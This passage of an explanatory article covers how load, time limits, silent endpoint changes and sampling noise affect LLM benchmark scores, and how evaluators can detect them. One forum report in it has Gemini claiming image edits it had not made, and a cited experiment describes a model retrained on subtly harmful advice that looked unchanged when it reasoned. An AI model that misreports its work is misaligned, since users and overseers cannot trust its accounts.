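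Studies that repeat a test after weeks or months can find step changes in scores but not daily cycles. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested several GPT models over 18 months on predicting a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs to move freely through it. GPT-4o's typical error varied by up to 43%, which the paper attributes to a change OpenAI made to the endpoint on 20 November 2024. The other models' errors varied by 9% to 19%.

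Tschisgale and Wulff cite a 2025 study by Gupta, Virostko and Kaufmann, who asked several hosted models the same radiology questions three times, a month apart, and found measurable changes. Three dates are too few to distinguish a trend from a sudden shift or random variation, and monthly testing cannot separate the effect of the hour from that of everything else that changed between tests.

Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026), in *Large language models in radiology exams*, asked models the same 100 radiology questions twice, one week apart. They measured agreement between the two rounds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.872, while Grok-4 and ChatGPT-5 were moderately consistent. Random token sampling lowers kappa even if the model has not changed, so these differences are not evidence of drift.

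*Agents of Discovery* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of load. Its researchers ran GPT-4.1 on the same machine-learning task on five days, including a weekend. Replies were faster at the weekend, probably because fewer people were using the API, but the average quality of the results stayed about the same. The quality comparison covers only successful runs. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the researchers considered normal. If load can make a run fail, excluding failures would hide part of its effect. Anthropic has remarked that agents' pass rates do vary with the time of day.

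### What users notice

Many users believe chatbots get worse at busy times. In *Does Gemini think differently at different times of the day*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user on the US east coast described using Gemini to create and edit images for short stories. In the mornings it often got an image right within a few attempts. From the early afternoon it began to misplace objects, change the style without being asked, or report edits it had not made. The user wondered whether the cause was load from other time zones.

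Mornings would seem better even if the servers were equally busy all day, because other things also changed during the user's day. Each edit started from an already edited image, and the user noticed that images deteriorated after many edits. The user also tended to reach the daily limit for the better image model soon after the trouble began, and then had to continue with a weaker one.

Such a report can still suggest what to test. Someone could submit the same image and instruction in new conversations at 09:00 and 15:00 each day for several weeks, and have another person judge the results without knowing the hour. If the afternoon images were still worse, the user's own habits could not be the reason.

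## Why are agent benchmarks with time limits more exposed to load?

Under a time limit, slow replies can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed, whereas they don't lower the score on a question-and-answer test. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect by hour of the day. The effect is probably a point or two when limits are tight and close to zero when they are generous.

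### How a delay becomes a failure

Terminal-Bench, a widely used agent benchmark, gives models tasks such as compiling a program or repairing a code repository. The model works in a container, an isolated software environment that usually runs on a rented machine. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each task to a timed exam, with instructions, a program that grades the result, and limits on time, memory and processor cores. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to the container and returns the output until the model stops or time runs out.

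Agent benchmarks with time limits are more exposed to load because the clock keeps running while the model waits. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, point out that slow replies, repeated requests and software downloads all count against the same time limit as solving the problem. Two causes of lost time stood out in their logs. Delays and retries used up part of the limit when the provider's capacity did not cover all the runs in progress, and downloads took longer when several runs shared one test machine's network connection.

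Agent benchmarks that have time limits compare most directly with cloud benchmarks. The model's API and the test machine are both shared cloud services, and a slowdown in either one lengthens the run, as it would in an ordinary cloud benchmark. The agent then loses points if it runs out of time before finishing.

Failed calls are a second way load can affect agent benchmarks, because an agent makes many calls per task. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* that most of the model and benchmark combinations they tested averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task. If each call had a 0.1% chance of failing permanently, a run of 60 calls would be cut short 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single question. Retrying failed calls prevents most of these losses but takes time.

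Unlike the effects of batch rounding, these losses don't cancel out, because a delay almost always hurts. One exception is a run that Gupta and colleagues describe, in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed a bug correctly after 15% of its steps, then rewrote the fix and failed. A timeout before the rewrite would have left the correct fix in place.

### Anthropic's test of memory and processor limits

A run can also fail because the test machine kills the container for using too much memory. The main study of this problem is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026.

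Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud and noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard's. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark specifies memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard used a service that tolerated brief excesses.

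The company then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It published these results for three of them:

| Maximum resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, not significant (p = 0.40) |
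| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Anthropic concluded that resources up to three times the specification make the test more reliable without making it easier, because most runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. The scores alone don't establish this. If the 3.7% of runs that no longer crashed had passed about as often as other runs, say 50% to 60% of the time, the success rate would have risen by about two points, which is roughly what happened. Anthropic says its data on individual runs support its interpretation.

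Above three times the specification, the extra resources cut errors by 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In a task about fitting a statistical model, for example, some models begin by installing a standard set of data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models program the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory.

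Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix problems in real software projects. The company varied the memory available for 227 problems and ran each one 10 times per setting. With five times the usual memory, scores were 1.54 points higher. Anthropic gave no p-value, and sampling noise alone could give the difference a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points. However, scores rose with every increase in memory, as you would expect if the effect were real.

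Anthropic varied the resources in all these experiments, not the time of day. A container normally has the same limits at noon as at midnight, so the 6-point gap doesn't measure how scores change over a day. Load could matter if a container's memory cap is higher than its reserved amount, because the extra memory is available only while other containers on the machine aren't using it. An evaluator who runs many tasks at once could then lose containers that would have survived on a less busy machine.

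The article mentions the time of day once. Anthropic had "observed anecdotally" that pass rates fluctuate over the day, probably because API response times vary with traffic and incidents, but it had not formally measured the effect. The observation deserves some weight because Anthropic tests its models often and knows its own servers. Without figures, though, readers can't tell whether the company saw a daily cycle, a few outages or ordinary scatter. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), ordinary scatter could explain a rise from 31% to 33% between single runs.

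Anthropic advises evaluators to run coding tests at several times of day and on several days, to average out such differences. It also notes that a provider can reserve hardware for its own tests, while outside evaluators can't easily do so. A provider's published score may therefore come from less busy hardware than an outsider uses to check it.

### Evidence that speed changes scores

*Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, shows how strongly response speed can affect a timed score. It counts the response time of every query, so a robot can miss its chance to act while the model is still writing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 0.8% of tasks when Microsoft's cloud delivered 18 tokens per second, and on 3.0% at 26 tokens per second. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 1.0% when Google's cloud delivered 22 tokens per second, and on 8.2% at 36. Both models still failed every task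 that required a response within a few seconds.

Coding benchmarks allow minutes or hours, but their time limits still affect the results. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. More than half of the failed runs timed out. The share was 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness and 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Some models then got up to 32 times the standard time limit. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. The extra time closed most of that gap, and it cut the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. With Terminus-2, the models had mostly been too slow rather than unable to solve the tasks. A busy server would rarely slow a model down this much, but it would cause failures in the same way, by making the model run out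 of time.

Gupta and colleagues ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its usual time and memory limits. Removing the limits raised scores by 5.6 points on average, with gains for individual models ranging from 0.7 to 11.9 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but were reliably solved without them. A slowdown would probably affect mainly the tasks that already finish close to the time limit.

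The tasks most exposed to load will often be the hard ones. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) measured how long agents worked on tasks from many benchmarks and found that successful runs take longer on harder tasks. Successful runs also took longer with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 than with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, especially on hard tasks. If every provider slowed down by the same percentage at noon, the slower models could lose more successes to the time limit, and the ranking could change.

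### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has a limit of 30 minutes per task, and a model passes 60% of its runs when the provider's servers are lightly loaded. Each run spends 70% of its time waiting for the model and 30% running commands. At noon, the model's replies take 20% longer, so each run takes 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.14 times as long.

A run that would have taken 26.3 minutes now takes 30, which is the time limit, so any success that used to take longer than 26.3 minutes becomes a failure. If 3% of the successes used to take between 26.3 and 30 minutes, the pass rate drops from 60% to 58.2%.

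The next table instead covers the case where successes are spread evenly over the last minutes before the limit, at the same density as in the first row.

| Time spent waiting for the model | Slowdown of the model | Run takes longer by | Successes lost if longer than | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 14% | 26.3 minutes | 58.2% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 27.8 minutes | 58.9% |
| 70% | 50% | 35% | 22.2 minutes | 56.2% |
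| 70% | 2% | 1.4% | 29.6 minutes | 59.8% |

Estimates of the time spent waiting for the model differ. In tests by Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, tools took up to 28.7% of the time on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, which leaves about 70% for the model. *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports that tools took 40% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 35% on SWE-bench Verified. *AgentCgroup* (2026) attributes only 40% to 45% of the time to the model, partly because its total includes startup time for the container and the agent.

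The size of the slowdown matters more. A 50% slowdown is about the difference between the two speeds that *Roboclock* measured for each model. The last row uses 2%, the difference between noon and the early morning in the largest cloud study, and this lowers the score by only 0.2 points. If the test machine also ran 2% slower in the first row, the run would take 14.6% longer instead of 14%. The variation that cloud benchmarks have measured on rented machines would therefore hardly affect the score. A large daily effect would require much bigger swings in the speed of the model's API.

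Response times for individual API calls vary a lot. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) measured a coefficient of variation of 26% for GPT-4o's response times, and 16% with OpenAI's more expensive priority service. But much of this variation averages out within a run. If 50 calls varied independently by 26%, their total time would vary by only about 4%. A slowdown would have to last for most of the run to lower the score by as many points as in the first row.

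The example also assumes that every run that reaches the time limit fails. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the model has left in the container, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of runs that timed out still passed. A run that needed only another minute or two may well have already produced the right result, so the true loss would be somewhat below 1.8 points.

### How Terminal-Bench changed its limits

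Terminal-Bench's organisers recognised early that time limits are part of the test. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why they withdrew an apparent first-place score from a company called OpenBlock Labs, which had set a limit of 30 minutes for every task although most tasks allowed only five. The organisers' reason was that "timeouts affect task difficulty". OpenBlock Labs then submitted a score under the correct limits and still came first.

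At that time, the task writers set the limits, and some set them too low. Version 2.1 of the benchmark, released in May 2026, corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of these had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Under the new rule, the reference solution and the grading program should normally need no more than two thirds of any limit. The team changed the time limit for four tasks, the memory for seven and the number of processor cores for two.

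Scores rose by as much as 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but Buchanan and colleagues attribute about 63% of the total change in pass rates to five tasks whose grading programs had rejected valid solutions. On the three tasks where only the resource limits changed, average pass rates rose from 75% to 87%, from 15% to 18%, and from 8% to 10%.

The rule gives the reference solution enough time to finish despite a moderate slowdown, but a model needs more time because it has to find a solution first. This is why so many failed runs on version 2.1 still ended at the time limit.

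Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed most of the remaining time pressure. Following Anthropic's method, the organisers ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception. It sometimes ran out of time and used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5. The organisers also require a new major version and new runs whenever the resources change, so that nobody compares scores from different limits by mistake.

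With an eight-hour limit, the 14% slowdown in the example would cause failures only among successful runs that normally take more than seven hours. A 30-minute run would take 34 minutes and still pass.

### What generous limits do to the score

Whether a time limit is generous depends on how long the runs take. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, the slowest tenth of runs on one type of task took about three minutes or more, and a one-minute limit sharply reduced scores. On another type of task, nine in ten runs finished within 106 seconds, and a five-minute limit did not meaningfully reduce scores.

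Raising the time limit also changes the score from a measure of whether a model can solve a task quickly on a particular service to a measure of whether it can solve the task at all. People comparing the abilities of two models will usually prefer a generous limit, because the score then depends less on how busy the provider was, though a tight limit may be more useful to someone choosing an assistant for urgent repairs.

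*Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% under the benchmark's standard time limits and 92.1% with a four-hour limit and the corrections from version 2.1. With the same changes, GPT-5.4 improved from 68.3% to 75.3%. Part of each gain came from the corrected tasks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of time.

Developers have also chosen their own limits for version 2.1. *Motif 3* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allowed at least two hours per task, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allowed five hours. Scores under these limits are less sensitive to load but not directly comparable with scores under the standard limits.

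### Counting, excluding or repeating failed runs

A longer limit doesn't help when an API call fails permanently or a test machine crashes, and evaluators differ in how they score these failures. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the model, whatever the cause. If 5% of runs at noon failed for reasons unrelated to the task, a pass rate of 60% would fall to 57%. The lower figure reflects what a customer would have experienced at that hour, but it combines the model's ability with the reliability of two cloud services.

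Excluding the broken runs removes that mixture but can bias the score upward. Long runs make more calls, so they are more likely to break off. Since hard tasks tend to need longer runs, the remaining runs would contain too many easy tasks. In their analysis of why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of the original runs because of infrastructure errors.

Repeating broken runs keeps the balance between tasks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, required 768 scored runs from eight agents. Another 215 runs ended because API calls kept failing and 108 because of infrastructure cancellations, and the paper reports that continued or new runs replaced them. The timing of these replacements depended partly on when the API was available, so they may come disproportionately from quieter hours. The final score then reflects how the model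 performs when the service is working, and a daily cycle in failed calls would largely disappear from it.

Time limits are harder to handle fairly because either the model or the provider can make a run slow. *SkillsBench* (2026) counts a timed-out run only when no properly completed run can replace it. This reduces the effect of slow servers, but it also favours models that often waste time, since some of their failures are left out. *Accelerate Bench* counts timed-out runs as the agent's failures, so slow replies at a busy hour can lower its scores, even though failed calls can't.

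## How can an evaluator tell a daily cycle from noise or a silent change?

To tell a daily cycle or a silent change from noise in test scores, an evaluator usually needs thousands of answers, collected at different hours over several whole weeks. Detecting only a silent change takes much less testing, because it doesn't require a benchmark.

### Why scores need more data than throughput

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two groups of measurements, such as noon and night. The number of measurements to collect in each group is

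*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / *d*²

*d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances (squared standard deviations) of a single measurement in each group. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. The squared bracket is about 7.85.

ShuffleBench ran 2.5% faster on Saturdays than on Wednesdays, and single runs had a standard deviation of 3.7%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 35 runs for each day (7.85 × (3.7² + 3.7²) / 2.5²).

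If a model gets 60% of test questions right, and each answer is scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the variance of one answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. To detect a difference of two percentage points, the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.02², or about 9,400 answers per group. This is many more than the number of results needed for ShuffleBench, because one ShuffleBench result averages 12 minutes of work on almost 300 million records, while one answer is only right or wrong.

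Asking the same questions in both groups reduces the number of answers needed. Part of the 0.24 variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and this part cancels when the questions are the same. What remains is the within-question variance, the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over all questions, where *pᵢ* is the model's chance of solving question *i*. If this is 0.10, the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.10 + 0.10) / 0.02², or about 3,900 answers per group. On a 500-question test, the model would have to answer each question eight times at noon and eight times at night.

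| Difference to detect | Answers per group, different questions | Answers per group, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 38,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 points | 151,000 | 63,000 |

The figures in the last column are for an evaluator who cares only about these particular questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for drawing conclusions about similar questions too, which adds a term for how much the difference varies from question to question. Suppose the two-point drop came entirely from 2% of the questions, which went from always right to always wrong. The extra term would be about 0.02, and with eight answers per question at each hour, the evaluator would need about 880 questions instead of 490.

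### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this scatter in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

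The standard deviation of a single score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a within-question variance of 0.015² × 500, or 0.11, close to the 0.10 assumed above. With that standard deviation, an evaluator who ran the test once at noon and once at night would see a gap of two points or more about a third of the time, even if the hour made no difference. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference takes nine full runs per group and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

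Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the scatter. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced identical text for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file for the bug and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Two of the models ran on the researchers' own servers, and the third, Devstral 2, ran on the API of its developer, Mistral. Devstral's scores had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.7 points, within the range of the other two, so the hosted service added no obvious scatter. However, a standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value.

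*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because a different set of questions would have given a different score. In comparisons between two models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question removes much of the noise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison to be statistically significant. Matching the scores question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

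Wang also shows that evaluators should estimate prediction noise from the individual questions, not from the scatter of a few total scores. In an example with five runs of 100 questions, the estimate from total scores has 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. An evaluator can compare the two estimates to look for drift. If the total scores vary clearly more from hour to hour than the individual questions imply, the expected score probably changed.

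Some common shortcuts make the noise look smaller than it is. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent evidence about a model's general ability. He also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that does these calculations correctly. In one public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

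### A design that separates the explanations

An evaluator with a reasonable budget could divide the day into six four-hour blocks and test in all of them for four weeks. Each day, a program would draw 143 of the 500 questions and send them in random order at a random time within every block. Each question would come up on about eight days, and each block would collect about 4,000 answers, enough to detect a two-point difference between two blocks chosen in advance. If the evaluator instead compared all 15 pairs of blocks and picked the largest gap, that gap would often be statistically significant by chance.

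Running tests at random times makes them less likely to coincide repeatedly with something else that happens on schedule, such as an automated job on the evaluator's own network. Weekdays and weekends may also differ, so testing for whole weeks keeps them in proportion. A ten-day test would count some days of the week twice.

The evaluator should compare the blocks within each day and then average the 28 daily differences. A brief fault one afternoon could affect all 143 answers collected in that hour, so treating them as independent evidence about afternoons in general would exaggerate the precision. If the true afternoon dip varied from day to day with a standard deviation of two points, the chance of detecting an average dip of two points would fall from 80% to about 70%.

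For each answer, the program should record the time to the first token, the speed of the following tokens, the length, and any errors or retries. It should also record the model name and system fingerprint when the API returns them, and put failed requests in a separate category.

It also helps to record refusals and how much the model reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared one hosted model's behaviour in June and August under the same name. One component of its bias had halved while a related one had not changed, so a single summary score could have hidden the drift. The model had also begun to refuse two questions about veterinary care. It reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in every run under a later configuration meant to restore its earlier behaviour.

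When an evaluator repeats a question, the provider may reuse a stored answer, which would hide drift. In 2024, Fireworks disclosed that it reused stored answers for prompts with similar meanings. An evaluator can check for this by looking for long answers that repeat word for word at a temperature of 1.

The same program should also send the questions to a second provider of the same model and, if the model's weights are open, to a machine that nobody else uses. Testing that machine at the same hours, through the same network and with the same grading software, exposes problems on the evaluator's side.

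| Explanation | Hosted model | Second provider | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Hours that look bad in the first two weeks don't stay bad in the next two | No repeating pattern | No repeating pattern |
| Load at the provider | Scores dip at the same hours, probably less at weekends | No dip, or one of a different size or at different hours | No dip |
| Silent change | Scores shift on one date and stay there | No shift on that date | No shift |
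| Evaluator's network or software | Scores dip at the same hours | The same dip | The same dip |

A similar dip at both providers could come from the evaluator's own equipment or from both providers being busy in the afternoon. If the private machine showed no dip, the evaluator's equipment would be an unlikely cause.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a private copy, testing whether an API's answers match those of the authentic model run locally. The test can reveal quantization, harmful retraining or a substituted model. For closed models such as GPT-6, only the developer and its partners have the weights. An evaluator can still run an open model privately to check the network and the grading, but this won't show how the closed model behaves without load.

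### Why a link with latency would not prove the cause

A link between slow replies and low scores does not by itself show that load lowered the scores. Even on an idle server, a model may reason for longer on a hard question and still get it wrong. Comparing answers to the same question helps only partly, because the model may reason at length and fail on one attempt but not on the next. The time to the first token is a better measure of load, since it depends less on the length of the answer.

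Even if scores fall when the time to the first token rises, server load may not be the cause. A provider's engineers may install updates during working hours, when the servers are also busy, and a faulty update would then lower scores at about the same time as replies slow down.

An evaluator can just as easily miss a real effect of load. If a provider kept replies fast under heavy load by switching to a method that uses less compute, latency would stay the same while quality fell. The evaluator would find no correlation between latency and quality, even though load caused the drop. Replies could even be faster at the hours when quality was lowest.

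Establishing the cause requires changing the load while keeping everything else the same. On a private machine, an evaluator can add artificial traffic at randomly chosen hours and compare the scores with and without it. Because the busy hours are random, other things that vary with the time of day can't explain a difference. This would show how load affects one model with one set of software, as the GSM8K experiment by Xin and colleagues did. For a commercial service, only the provider can run the equivalent test.

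### Checking the method itself

Kaplan recommends testing an evaluation the way one would test a laboratory scale. The simplest check is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. An evaluator studying daily cycles could randomly split each block's answers into two halves. If the analysis found "drift" between the halves in more than about 5% of these splits, it would be underestimating the noise.

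A positive control tests whether a method can detect a real change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used as positive controls two shortcuts that had damaged a model's output in an earlier experiment. The method detected both and ranked them correctly, although the size of the damage differed from the prediction by about a factor of two. In a drift study, the evaluator could secretly lower the reasoning effort for some answers and check whether the analysis detects the drop.

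Finding no significant cycle doesn't mean that there is none. A study with ten answers per time slot, like the GPT-4o series, has a standard error of about eight points in each slot and can easily miss a real effect. Kaplan therefore uses an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and reports "no change" only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit. With a limit of two points and a within-question variance of 0.10, this takes about 4,300 answers per group if there is no real difference.

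A steady score also doesn't prove that the weights are the same. Kaplan retrained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, up to three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to behavioural tests looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, they changed steadily as the harmful share rose.

### Cheaper tests for a changed endpoint

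A benchmark is an inefficient way to detect a silent change, because it reduces each answer to right or wrong. Other methods compare the outputs themselves.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from two sources, such as an API and the original weights. They count the positions where two texts have the same character or token, and check whether texts from the same source match more often than texts from different sources. They then shuffle the texts between the two groups many times and repeat the calculation to see how large a gap chance would produce.

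In simulations, the test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large. Text from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original weights' text about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

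The test can also compare an API with itself at another time. An evaluator looking for a daily cycle could compare afternoon answers with a reference set of night-time answers from the same days. But a positive result would only show that the text had changed, which may not mean that accuracy had changed. On programming problems, the distance between two sources explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed, partly because models can be wrong in different ways.

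Chauvin and colleagues compared this test with a benchmark and with their own method, which tracks the probabilities of a reply's first token. They made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with only one step of extra training. They report each method's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

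| Method | What it uses | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Right and wrong answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of the answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing did poorly here because many of the alterations were tiny. Alterations that small may not matter to an evaluator.

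*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, describes a method that works even when an API doesn't return probabilities. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

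To find such prompts, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each and kept those that produced different answers. They sampled each of these 50 times as a reference. A later check took 15 requests, three for each of five prompts. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on a similar but larger collection of altered models, and cost $2.20 a year.

They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The host Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public change log. On 29 January 2026, it had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

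These methods are less suited to finding a daily cycle in quality. Batch rounding can also change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, so the mix of tokens could change between noon and night even if the quality of long answers didn't. Tests of the first token would also miss a provider that only shortened its answers at busy hours. The method needs a temperature at or near 0, which many of the newest models don't allow, and it failed for two models on Amazon's Bedrock because the service hid the start of their reasoning.

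Faults that affect only a few requests are also hard to catch. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, an evaluator sending one request an hour for a full day would have had an 82% chance of seeing no misrouted requests.

When one of these tests finds a change, it can't identify the cause. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

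### Monitoring without too many false alarms

An evaluator who tests for a change every day at the 5% significance level has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks.

One solution is an e-process, which *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies to detecting watermarks. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets each day that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the total is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the total every day and raise the alarm when it reaches 20 dollars.

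*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that also accumulates evidence over time, by repeatedly comparing an endpoint's answers with earlier ones. The comparisons showed large differences in stability between providers of the same model, and even within a single provider.

### Separating a step from a cycle

The invented scores near the beginning, from four runs a day for six days, contain both a daily cycle and a step. To find the step, the evaluator first averages each day's four scores. Every average covers the same four times of day, so the cycle affects all six equally.

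| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70.3 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.9 |

Next, the evaluator tries every possible date for a step. For each date, they calculate the average daily score before the step and the average after it, then add up the squared differences between each daily score and the average for its period. A smaller total means the step fits better.

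| Step after day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared distance | 19.9 | 15.1 | 0.4 | 13.0 | 20.4 |

A step after day 3 fits by far the best, with an estimated size of 4.1 points and a standard error of about 0.4 points from sampling noise. Trying several dates makes it easier to find a step by chance, so the evaluator should simulate many series without a step and check how large the best-fitting step usually is. A step of 4.1 points would almost never appear in these simulations.

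To find the cycle, the evaluator subtracts each day's average from that day's scores and then averages the results by hour. The subtraction removes the step. The 03:00 scores are 2.1 points above the daily average, the 15:00 scores are 2.0 points below it, and the other two hours are within 0.1 points of it. The gap between 03:00 and 15:00 is 3.8 points before the step and 4.2 points after it, so the same cycle continues.

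Comparing the two periods in this way also helps when a silent change starts a daily cycle. If a provider installed software with a bug that affected only large batches, a cycle would begin on the day of the update. If the update came midway through the whole period, fitting a single cycle to all the data would give about half the cycle's true size.

The probability tracking method removes daily cycles in a similar way. It compares the average of 24 hourly samples with the average of the next 24. Each average covers a full day, so a daily cycle cancels out and a lasting change remains. Chauvin and colleagues found no such change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's API between June and December 2025, which includes the months of the physics series. This is evidence against a lasting change in that period, but not against a daily cycle, since checking for one would require sorting the same records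 by hour.

Smoothing out a weekly pattern requires averaging over more than 24 hours. If scores were lower at weekends, a 24-hour average would fall on Saturday and recover on Monday, which might look like two step changes. The method based on near-ties counts a change only if the readings stay on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for as long, so a two-day weekend dip would not count.

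### What to do on a small budget

An evaluator who can afford only 2,000 answers can't measure a daily cycle of one or two points. If they collect 1,000 answers to the same questions at each of two times of day, and the within-question variance is 0.10, the smallest difference they would detect 80% of the time is about four points. The money is better spent on keeping a possible cycle from distorting the result.

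An evaluator comparing two models can alternate between them so that each answers the same questions at nearly the same times. A problem with the evaluator's network then affects both about equally, and so does a busy period if both models come from the same provider. Different providers may be busy at different hours, so it also helps to spread the test over several days and times of day, and neither change requires more answers.

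Questions with a success rate near 50% are the most useful for detecting drift. If a decline in ability has the same effect on the log-odds of every question, one answer to such a question gives about as much information as five answers to a question with a 95% success rate. An evaluator could pick 50 of these questions in a pilot test and reuse them. The pilot scores should not be used as the baseline, because some questions will have scored near 50% by luck. The same decline would also lower scores more on these questions than on a typical test.

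*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a small fixed set of this kind and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. For long studies, it also suggests regular checks, such as every three months. Between these checks, evaluators can run a cheap endpoint test daily or hourly, and run a full test when it detects a change.

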